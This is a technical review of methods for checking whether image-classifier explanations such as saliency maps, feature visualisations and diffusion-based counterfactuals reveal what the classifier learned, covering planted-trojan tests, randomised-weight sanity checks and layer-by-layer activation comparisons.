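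The researchers measured the activation that each combination reached but did not count what the images contained. A count would help, because when two generators reach the same activation with visibly different pictures, the differences cannot matter much to the unit overall, unless they cancel out. However, all eight generators come from one family trained on ImageNet, so they probably share many tendencies.

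### Planting a feature

The uncertainty about what a network uses disappears if researchers teach it a feature deliberately. They can then check whether the pictures reveal it.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve such features, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a strawberry that made the network label a red wolf a goose. Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, and the network learned to label many images containing one "cicada". The team then ran nine tools that build images meant to make the network give the wrong label. For each trojan, participants looked at a tool's ten best images and tried to pick the trigger from eight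 options. The study had 1,000 participants.

Guessing among the eight options would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool raised people's average above 50%. Two of the best tools use an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong label when pasted into other photographs. No tool reliably helped people identify the style triggers, even though the elephant-skin style produced the wrong label in every test image. A feature can therefore dominate a network's output without being recognisable in the pictures the tools make. The task was also easier than naming a trigger without options, and Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find.

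People did best when they saw the results of all nine tools together, though the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues suggest that the tools complement each other because each has a different prior. They also warn that a network may respond to a hidden pattern in a generated patch instead of the object that people recognise. To address this, one of their tools, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that the network represents similarly to the generated patches. It then pastes those images into photographs to test whether the network gives the wrong label.

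*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* applies the idea to counterfactual images. Its simplest test uses pictures of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the label, but the background's brightness is correlated with the label in the training data. The background covers more pixels, and the network learns to rely on it, so a good counterfactual should change the background. The test compares DiME, its faster variant FastDiME, ACE and the paper's own method, SCE, which follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the network through a diffusion model.

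The middle column of the table below compares how often the background changed with how often it should have. A score of 100 means the two rates match. The last column shows the effect of retraining the network on counterfactuals corrected by a simulated user who knows the right answers. The score is the share of the network's errors that disappear on data without the false correlation.

| Method | Labels flipped | Background score | Errors removed |
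|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7 | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0 | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4 | -3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 103.9 | 93.4% |
| SCE without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 55.1 | 32.8% |
| SCE without smoothing | 2.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% |

DiME's explanations flipped almost a third of the labels but weren't useful, because they didn't reveal the feature that the network mainly relied on. The last two rows suggest that the diffusion model didn't cause this failure. Removing it from SCE made the planted feature harder to find, and removing the smoothing made the search fail almost completely. In this case, a second model helped show what the network had learned, as long as the search could get past small irregularities in the network's response.

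The differences were similar with photographs of faces, where the researchers added a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles. DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but retraining on its pictures removed only 3.0% of the errors. SCE flipped 94.0% and removed 69.6%. On tissue images, where all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, even SCE removed only 22.0% of the errors, so success with squares is evidently a poor predictor of success with medical images.

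Retraining is also an imperfect test, because unusual pictures with correct labels can improve a classifier even if they reveal nothing about it. A diffusion model that changed backgrounds at random might also remove some of the errors. Retraining on pictures made without the classifier's influence would show how much of the gain depends on the explanation.

More recent work leaves this question open. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of repairing networks that had learned a planted shortcut, using synthetic and real images. They made the task realistically hard by keeping the training sets small and leaving the shortcut in the validation data. Retraining on counterfactuals was the most consistently effective method. This suggests that counterfactuals are useful, though Bender helped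 develop the method, and a successful repair is only indirect evidence that the pictures had exposed the shortcut. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends diffusion counterfactuals to networks that predict a number instead of a label. In some of its examples the pictures reveal false correlations, but we can't tell from examples how often the method misses one.

Researchers can also know the correct answer in advance by writing the decision rule themselves. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, built a logistic regression that classified faces as attractive or unattractive from a few attributes, whose values another network supplied. They used a face generator to increase or decrease one attribute at a time and recorded how often the classification changed. The results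 broadly matched the known coefficients. For example, more baldness often changed the classification from attractive to unattractive, and more makeup or youth often did the reverse.

That match would be more convincing if one of the coefficients had been zero. The generator often changes several attributes together, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate the effects well. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a generator that adds one unit of grass also adds 0.8 units of mower on average. The score of a classifier that ignores grass would rise by $0.8a$, so grass would seem to matter. A check that includes only attributes the rule uses cannot detect this error.

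The second model can also spoil a planted-feature test. If a diffusion model learned from the same tagged photographs as the classifier, it may associate tags with smiles and add one for any classifier, which would make the test look successful. It would be better to train the diffusion model on photographs where the tag appears at random, so that it can draw tags but doesn't associate them with smiles, and then compare a network that learned the shortcut with one that didn't. If the tag changes along with the smile only for the first network, that network must be the cause.

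### Sampling the same response many times

Planting a feature requires control over the training data. If the network is already trained, one can instead generate many pictures that produce the same response and look at what they have in common.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model to generate images from the representation that a ResNet-50 computes near its end, a list of 2,048 numbers. They then generated several images from the representation of one photograph and compared them. They reasoned that the representation must have retained whatever stays constant across the images and lost whatever varies greatly.

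They used this mainly to compare networks trained with labels and self-supervised networks, which are trained without them. The backgrounds and the style of the object stayed much the same from image to image for the self-supervised networks but varied considerably for the network trained with labels, although the background's colours tended to persist. If that held for lawn mowers, a network trained with labels might keep the green of a lawn but few of its other details.

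This reasoning depends on the prior. As with guided diffusion, images that have the same representation should appear in whatever proportions the prior gives them. Suppose the network has discarded all information about the ground, and the second model puts 95% of its mowers on grass. Seven samples, the number in one of the researchers' comparisons, would then all show grass about 70% of the time ($0.95^7\approx0.70$). If the second model put only half its mowers on grass, this would happen less than 1% of the time. With a narrow prior, the method therefore can't distinguish a feature that the network retained from one that the second model almost always draws.

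Restarting a search has the same problem. Xiao and Kreiman ran their search from ten random starts and found that the resulting images differed in pixels but shared colours and shapes. These shared features may come from the unit, the generator or both.

The second model can also leave out something that the network retained. Bordes and colleagues found that their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet photographs, poorly reproduced maps of street scenes in which flat colours mark the road, cars and buildings. They kept the network unchanged and trained another diffusion model on such maps. The new images almost matched the originals. The representation therefore contained much more than the first model could reproduce, and the researchers recommend training the diffusion model on the kind of images under study. The drawback is that a model trained only on these maps has a very narrow prior,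 and might put the road at the bottom of the picture whatever the representation contains. To know how much of the match came from the network, one would also need to see what the new model generates from the representation of a different street.

The researchers' most useful check changes the photograph while the network and the diffusion model stay fixed. They zoomed in or out, removed the colour or shifted the object, then generated images from the new representation. The generated images reflected the changes in size and colour. This is strong evidence that the representation retained those changes, because the diffusion model received no other information about the photograph. The same check would work with a photograph of a lawn mower on concrete. If the generated images show concrete, the network has retained something about the ground, even if the diffusion model often draws grass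 by default.

If the samples still show grass, the network may have lost the information, or the diffusion model may have failed to use it. To measure how well the samples matched, Bordes and colleagues passed them back through the network and ranked real photographs by how close their representations were to those of the samples. For most of the networks trained without labels, the original photograph nearly always came first. For the network trained with labels, the original's average rank was 5.65. The researchers point out that such a network gives many images of a class nearly the same representation, so small errors can change the ranking. Still, some of the variety in its samples may come from the diffusion model failing to match the target representation. Comparisons between the networks also need particular care because each network had its own diffusion model, so the second model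 changed along with the network.

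## Randomising the network's weights

Training changes only a network's weights, so replacing them with random numbers removes everything the network has learned and leaves its architecture intact. If an explanation looks the same afterwards, it cannot have shown what the network learned. This *randomised-weight test* takes much less computation than retraining a network on altered photographs. Researchers developed it for explanations that involve no second model, and it needs several changes before it can distinguish a classifier's contribution from a generator's.

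### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the class score at each pixel. Many variants give cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these variants still depend on the classifier. They randomised the weights all at once, one layer at a time with the others intact, or cumulatively from the output layer towards the input. They then recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

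Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works backwards through the units. Its maps show crisp outlines of objects, and they stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those outlines by a coarse heat map called GradCAM, also stayed the same. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM on its own changed, so those two methods passed.

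An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. For given weights, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant in uniform regions and changes at edges, so outlines appear even if the weights are random. A map like this reflects the image and the architecture, so it would look the same whether or not the classifier had learned to rely on a watermark.

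Whether some methods passed depended on how the researchers measured similarity. One of them multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image's outline shows through even when the gradient is random. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after they had randomised many layers. Ranking the pixels by the size of their importance, regardless of sign, also gave similar results before and after randomisation, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. GradCAM passed, but according to structural similarity (SSIM), its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

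In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has to memorise the labels, and on new images it does no better than chance. Its gradients differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have found them reasonable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) has since applied both tests to networks that locate objects.

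### When a random network gives a sensible map

A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so any sensible saliency map will highlight it, whether the network is trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore argue that matching maps from the two networks are no evidence against the method that produced them. Ordinary ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

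They therefore designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should give different maps. One task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where the label depended only on the class from the espresso's group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs was right about 77% of the time. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one. So the method depends on the weights, at least on some tasks. The researchers judged a modest number of examples by eye, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that the maps never change.

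Plain gradients also passed on these tasks, so the test could not distinguish the two methods. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test requires too little to be very useful. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

The same caution applies to adjusted inputs. If a diffusion model gives every bald eagle a white head, a trained classifier and a random one could lead to the same picture even if the trained one relies heavily on white heads. The failed test would show that the picture is no evidence about the classifier, so we still wouldn't know whether the classifier uses white heads.

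### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test disagreed with another way of judging saliency maps. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this measure, although it does worse on the randomisation test.

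Part of the reason is that the similarity measure rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

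The cascade also leaves much of the network unchanged until its last steps. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights further up can make the network respond to it, and a correct map should leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. Large activations also tend to stay influential. By a theorem in the paper, if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with equally many members, the chance that random weights let the smaller group contribute more to a unit is about 3% at most. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They recommend using the test only to check whether random weights have any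 effect on a method's maps, and not to rank the methods that pass.

The order in which layers are randomised may also matter. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, started from the input layer, and the SSIM for Guided Backpropagation fell to around 0.1. Under shuffled labels it was 0.252, compared with 0.401 for integrated gradients, which had earlier passed or failed depending on the similarity measure. They count both methods as passing. Their maps are averages over a network that randomly switches off some of its units, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from 2018. They also compare the shuffled-label scores with a maximum of 1. Two networks trained on the *correct* labels from different random starts would probably score below 1 too, and without that figure nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the shuffling.

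Hedström et al. proposed two fixes for the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and presented them again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages each explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input, so that noise cancels out. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures how much the map's entropy rises, instead of making the pairwise comparison. A map with 90% of its pixels at one value and 10% at another has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one spread evenly over eight values has 3 bits. Hedström et al. report that both fixes make the test more reliable.

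The averaging also works well for explanations that use a second model, but the entropy measure doesn't. The measure relies on a random network producing messier explanations, and a diffusion model's prior keeps the picture orderly whatever the classifier's weights are.

### Whether to retrain the second model

A generator or diffusion model that learned only from photographs can stay unchanged when the classifier's weights are randomised. Some explanations instead use a model that learned from the classifier, and the result of the test may then depend entirely on whether the researcher retrains that model.

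Palacio and colleagues' decoder runs without the classifier after training. If a researcher then randomises the classifier and keeps the decoder, the images stay the same and the method automatically fails the test. The same is true of selectors such as L2X. A fair test requires retraining these models with the random classifier in place. A decoder that reads the classifier's activations, however, passes almost automatically. Activations from a random network are unlike anything it received in training, so its output will probably degrade badly even if it had been recognising the objects by itself.

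Retraining Palacio and colleagues' decoder through a random classifier would also test for encoding. The decoder is trained towards the true labels, but a random classifier has not learned which label belongs to which object. If the decoder and classifier together still labelled many new photographs correctly, the decoder must have learned which label belongs to which object and passed that on, which would be direct evidence of encoding. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because training through a random network may not work well. The images would also show whether the layers' strides alone cause the checkerboards.

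Random weights can also change the size of a classifier's gradients, and so how strongly it alters the picture. If the gradients become tiny, the model that makes the picture will produce much the same one as it would alone. A method that rescales the gradient to a fixed length, as LDCE does, will instead alter the picture as strongly as before, but in an arbitrary direction. One way to avoid these problems is to shuffle only the last layer, so that the unit for "lawn mower" receives the weights that belonged to "wooden spoon" and the rest of the classifier still works normally. When asked for a lawn mower, a method that gets its class information from the classifier should now draw a wooden spoon. If it draws a lawn mower, the information came from elsewhere, perhaps from the class name in a caption.

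### Comparing edits and switching the classifier off

Adjusted inputs often begin as the same photograph, which makes them look alike whatever the classifier does. Write an adjusted input as $x'=x_0+\delta$, where $x_0$ is the photograph and $\delta$ is the edit. Suppose two classifiers lead to completely unrelated edits, each with a variance of 0.04, and the photograph's pixel values have a variance of 1. If the edits are also unrelated to the photograph, the correlation between the two adjusted inputs is

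$$\frac{1}{1+0.04}\approx0.96$$

while the correlation between the edits is zero. The test should therefore compare the edits. This is the same effect that left the outline of a bird in maps that multiply the gradient by the image.

The test needs a prior-only baseline because the second model also contributes to the edits. For a steered diffusion model, the researcher starts from the same noisy photograph and sets the guidance to zero, as Jeanneret and colleagues did for DiME. For a search through a generator's codes, the baseline is the picture generated from the starting code. For a retrained autoencoder, it is the plain autoencoder's copy. If a method puts the class name in a caption, the baseline should keep the caption and switch off only the classifier.

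A random network cannot replace this baseline, because its guidance still changes the picture and its architecture affects how. Comparing the baseline with the random network's picture shows the effect of guidance by a network without learned weights, and comparing the random network's picture with the trained network's shows what the learned weights add.

Diffusion models also use random noise, so edits differ between runs even with the same classifier. The test therefore needs at least one more random seed. In an invented example, a researcher edits many photographs and averages the correlation between corresponding edits. Edits made with the trained network and two different seeds correlate at 0.90. Edits made with the trained network and a random one, again with different seeds, correlate at 0.85. The learned weights account for at most 0.05 of the drop, because changing the seed alone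 already lowers the correlation to 0.90. A researcher who used only one seed might have compared 0.85 with 1 and reported an effect of 0.15, three times as large.

Even the 0.05 is uncertain. If the correlations vary from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 0.1, then with 100 photographs the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.014. Part of the gap may also arise because one network drives the changes to the input more strongly than the other. A single set of random weights could be unusual, so it would be better to test several.

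A small difference between edits can still matter, since a smile takes up few pixels. The researcher should therefore also measure class content, for example by using independent classifiers to count the pictures that show a smile. Suppose they detect a smile in 90% of the pictures for the trained network, 10% for the random one and 9% for the baseline. Nearly all the smiles then depend on the learned weights, even though the edits agree at 0.85. If the figures were 90%, 85% and 84%, the second model would be producing most of the smiles by itself. Measuring realism wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the prior keeps the pictures realistic in both.

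### Why a pass proves little

A plain search over pixels would do extremely well on the comparison of edits. The search has no randomness, so two runs on a trained classifier from the same photograph produce identical faint static. A run on a random classifier produces unrelated static, so the correlation is close to zero. The edits therefore appear to depend entirely on the learned weights, yet the static is still uninformative to a viewer.

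Measuring class content would expose the static, since other classifiers would find no mower in it. It would not expose a second model that draws good mowers by itself and adds a faint pattern suited to each network it is trained with. That model's pictures would contain the right class, and the model could also pass the comparison of edits if the patterns were strong enough. To show that the mowers were the second model's work, the researcher would also have to check whether they still appeared when the network was random.

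*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, therefore treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient, and advises repeating the randomisation. Some researchers conclude more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original cascade with unsigned rank correlation, and takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although low similarity shows only that the weights affect the map.

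### Explainers with a second model

Few explainers that use a second model appear to have been tested this way. One is L-MAC, introduced in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024). It explains a classifier of everyday sounds with a decoder that selects parts of a recording for the user to listen to. Training rewards the decoder when the classifier gives its original answer on the selected parts but not on the rest.

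Paissan and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights progressively, starting from the output. L-MAC's selections lost their original focus, and their similarity to the original selections (SSIM) fell quickly once randomisation reached what the paper calls the fifth convolutional block. GradCAM's maps stayed practically unchanged. GradCAM had passed a randomisation test in 2018, so its result evidently depends on the data, the network or the measure.

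L-MAC's pass is hard to interpret because its decoder takes the activations of the classifier's four deepest layers as input, and Paissan and colleagues don't mention retraining it for the random networks. A decoder that wasn't retrained would probably fail on these unfamiliar activations, however it had been making its selections. The decoder also doesn't use the classifier's final scores, so randomising only the layer that computes them could not change the selection, even though the classifier's answers would become arbitrary. Retraining the decoder for a random classifier would be more informative, as long as the researchers also trained two decoders for the original classifier to see how much they differ.

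*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) had avoided some of these problems. Its explainer, audioLIME, uses a model that splits a song into tracks, such as drums and piano, and estimates how much each track matters to a music classifier. A single explanation reveals little, since a drum track sounds sensible whether or not the classifier uses it. The researchers therefore took ten untrained networks and counted which tracks came out as most important over many songs. The choice looked random. Counting the content of many explanations would also be useful for pictures of lawn mowers.

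For images, the best evidence comes from Väth and colleagues, who ran DVCE on a trained AlexNet and on one with random weights. DVCE combines the explained classifier's gradient with that of a robust helper, and they ran it with and without the helper. Each run covered 300 photographs with closely related target classes, such as cheetah and leopard. The table shows the share of adjusted inputs that three other classifiers labelled as the target class, calculated from the averages and changes that Väth and colleagues report.

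| Judging classifier | Trained, with helper | Random, with helper | Trained, no helper | Random, no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 43% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| ConvNeXt | 38% | 17% | 8% | 1% |
| Swin | 39% | 14% | 10% | 0% |

With the helper, a little under half of the class content remains when the explained network's weights are random. Väth and colleagues attribute this to the helper, and the last column supports this explanation. The column also suggests that the diffusion model rarely draws the target class by itself, though they report no run without any guidance. The shares varied widely between the original classes. They used only one random network and lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds.

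Without the helper, nearly all the class content depends on the learned weights, but there is very little of it. The trained AlexNet gives the target label to about 98% of these pictures, while the other classifiers agree on 10% or fewer. DVCE without its helper therefore passes the randomisation test but produces mostly adversarial images. The amount of visible change is again misleading, because most of it doesn't require any learning by the classifier. The perceptual distance from the originals is 0.22 for the random network's pictures and 0.28 for the trained network's.

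Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every picture that the explained classifier doesn't assign the target label. This would remove all the random AlexNet's pictures, since it gave none of them that label. But the trained AlexNet gave the target label to 99% of the pictures made with the helper, so nearly all of those would remain, along with whatever the helper added.

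## Whether adjusted inputs follow the same internal path as ordinary images

AlexNet gave the intended label to nearly all of DVCE's pictures, but the label alone doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Faithfulness in this sense concerns the internal path, meaning the activations from layer to layer.

An adjusted input can get a high score by an unusual route. Suppose the unit for "lawn mower" adds up the activations of four units in the layer below, which respond to wheels, handles, engine covers and grass. An ordinary photograph activates them at 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 8. A search could reach 9 by raising the grass unit to 9 and leaving the others at zero. If no photograph activates the grass unit that strongly, a researcher who studied the resulting image would learn about a response that the network never gives in ordinary use.

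### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this concern. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they optimised ten images for the class's unit in the last layer of Inception-V1. They chose the last layer because its units are meant to respond to known classes. The search used only hand-designed priors, such as randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at each step, and no second model.

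They then compared the activations that different images produce in each layer. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well two rankings agree. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{opt}}$ the average for an optimised image and a photograph of its class. The score is

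$$s=\frac{r_{\text{opt}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 when the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 when it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. For example, if the correlation is 0.60 between photographs of the same class, 0.40 between photographs of different classes, and 0.42 between the optimised image and photographs of its class, the score is $0.02/0.20=0.10$.

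The scores were around zero through the first two thirds of the layers, so the optimised images were only about as similar to photographs of their class as photographs of other classes are. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

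Low scores in the earliest layers would not be very worrying, since those layers respond to edges and simple textures, which an optimised image could reasonably fail to reproduce accurately. Low scores in the middle layers would matter more. Researchers have described the units there as responding to parts of objects, so if an optimised image shows the parts by which the network recognises a cat, those layers should respond much as they do to photographs of cats.

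### What a low score can mean

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network that could tell optimised images from photographs 99.49% of the time. To test whether a network processes any unfamiliar input strangely, they recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes. Pairs of photographs from the same class were still far more alike than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers.

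This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but both photographs in each pair came from the same collection. Two unusual photographs can resemble each other and still differ from ordinary ones. Pairing ImageNet photographs with paintings or sketches of the same class would be a closer comparison, because each pair would contain one ordinary image and one unusual one.

It would also be useful to compare optimised images with photographs of *other* classes. In the numerical example, the optimised image had a correlation of 0.42 with photographs of its own class. If its correlation with other classes were also 0.42, it would show no similarity specific to its class. If that correlation were only 0.25, the image would share something with its class but still differ from photographs in general. The score is 0.10 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

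The layout of the image probably matters too. The network's largest layer has 802,816 values because it computes each feature separately at every position. An optimised image often repeats a pattern across the frame, while a photograph usually has one object near the middle. Scattered dog heads might excite the same features as a photograph of a dog, but at different positions, and so get a low score. Averaging each feature over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference remains.

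The score is also unstable in layers where class makes little difference. If the two baselines are 0.415 and 0.400, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{opt}}$ changes the score by about 0.67. The researchers left out layers where the baselines were less than 0.01 apart and smoothed the curve, so the general trend is more trustworthy than the value for any one layer. The trend comes from ten classes and one network. Comparing all the validation images would have taken about 1,800 years at their computing speed.

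### Why the highest point is not enough

An optimised image approximates the input that gives a unit its highest activation, and some methods also produce one for the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing these two points is generally not enough to predict the activation for other inputs, so a better search would not solve the whole problem.

Let $f(x)$ be the activation for an image $x$, with pixel values and activations both between 0 and 1. Someone who has perfect visualisations knows

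$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max})$$

that is, where the function is smallest and largest, and its values there. Let $D$ be any rule that turns this knowledge into a prediction for every image. The theorem states that for every rule $D$ and every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

$$\sup_x\,\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

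The left side is the rule's largest error. Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ gives an error no larger than the right side, so the locations of the two points cannot guarantee any improvement on that guess.

The proof uses very simple functions. Suppose the input is a single number, and $f$ is 0 at $x=0.2$ and 1 at $x=0.8$. One function stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then climbs to 1. Another climbs from 0 to 1 between $x=0.2$ and $x=0.5$ and stays there. Both fit what we know, but at $x=0.5$ one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches create ties for the highest and lowest points, but tilting them slightly would remove the ties and barely change the example.)

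The theorem still holds if we know that $f$ is a neural network trained to minimise its error, or that $f$ always increases. A related theorem shows that we cannot even be sure from the two points whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are very restricted functions, such as a straight-line function of one input or, in some cases, a function known to change slowly.

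This also holds for linear functions of several inputs. A function with weights of 1 and 5 has the same highest point as one with weights of 5 and 1, because the search pushes both inputs to their limit in each case. The earlier two-feature example recovered a classifier's weights from an adjusted input, but its prior penalised extreme values in a known way. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a penalty can make linear functions predictable.

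When the pictures come from a generator, the search finds the one that the classifier responds to most strongly among all those the generator can make. Another classifier could respond most strongly to the same picture and respond differently to all the others. The same argument applies to methods that show the photographs that activate a unit most strongly.

These results show that someone can deliberately build a network whose visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on natural images. They are worst-case results, and the researchers leave open whether ordinary training often produces functions that mislead people. But people can learn something from visualisations of ordinary networks. In a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants who had seen a unit's visualisations could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it strongly, though example photographs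 helped them more. One photograph produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, so the task was easier than predicting the response to an arbitrary image.

Preliminary evidence also suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the direction of the search changed from one step to the next for 84 units of Inception-V1. Units with smaller changes in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of -0.36. The relationship largely disappeared when changes were measured over the entire search.

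### Adding a learned prior

We can't tell from the test on Inception-V1 how pictures from a generator or diffusion model would score. They would probably score higher, because a learned prior makes pictures more like photographs, and photographs of a class score 1 on average by definition. A higher score therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the pictures reveal more about the explained network. If Stable Diffusion draws a lawn mower from a caption, the picture might score close to 1 on Inception-V1 even though that network had no influence on it.

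Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* for a similar reason. They argue that such methods would inevitably do well on measures of closeness to photographs, because the prior forces the pictures to look natural.

A prior-only baseline, with pictures generated from the caption alone, would help here too. Suppose these pictures score 0.80 in some middle layer, and adding the classifier's guidance raises the score to 0.85. The guidance then accounts for only 0.05 of the score. If guidance instead lowered the score to 0.50, the classifier would be pulling the pictures away from the usual path, perhaps by adding a faint adversarial pattern.

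For counterfactual images, the comparison should include the original class as well as the target. When a method turns a zebra into a horse, one could look for the layer where the activations become closer to those of horses than of zebras. If this happens only near the output, while the activations for ordinary photographs of the two animals differ much earlier, the classifier probably labelled the altered image through a different internal path than it uses for photographs.

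Even a high score would not show whether the classifier uses the grass under a lawn mower. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass but not to cows, in a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test without revealing that the unit responds only to the grass. A picture of grass alone would represent the unit's response better, but it might well score lower because it lacks the other contents of cow photographs. Fel and colleagues also concede that a visualisation may have to differ from natural images to reveal a misleading cue that the network has learned, and would then score worse on their measures.

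### Path measurements for newer methods

Their own method, MACO, uses a much weaker prior. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and searches only the phases. This keeps the search from filling the image with fine noise but still lets it change where the shapes go.

Fel and colleagues measured how far the optimised images were from photographs of their class in a network's intermediate layers. When they used MACO instead of the older method that Geirhos and colleagues tested, the distance fell from 1,815 to 1,473 for a network called FlexiViT, from 1,817 to 1,097 for a vision transformer, and from 1,837 to 1,248 for a ResNet. MACO therefore brings the internal activations closer to those of photographs, but to know whether they are close enough, we would also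 need the distances between photographs of the same class and between photographs of different classes.

They also found a trade-off between high activation and a natural path. When they stopped cropping the image and adding noise during the search, FlexiViT's raw score for the class rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the distance from photographs rose from 618 to 707.

A study with 174 participants tested whether visualisations help people predict the network's behaviour, whatever path the images take through it, which is closer to what a user of visualisations wants to know. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and guessed which copy activated a unit more. Those who had seen MACO's images did significantly better than those who had seen images from the older method. The group that saw the older method's images did not do significantly better than people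 who had seen no visualisations.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it to excite a chosen feature more strongly. The paper claims that the network processes the results "along a natural circuit". That is plausible, but the network already processed the photograph naturally before the method changed it. If the unchanged photograph scored 1 for similarity to natural processing and the accentuated one scored 0.9, most of that similarity would have come from the original photograph. It would be more informative to compare the change in activations with the difference in activations between photographs that excite the feature strongly and photographs that don't.

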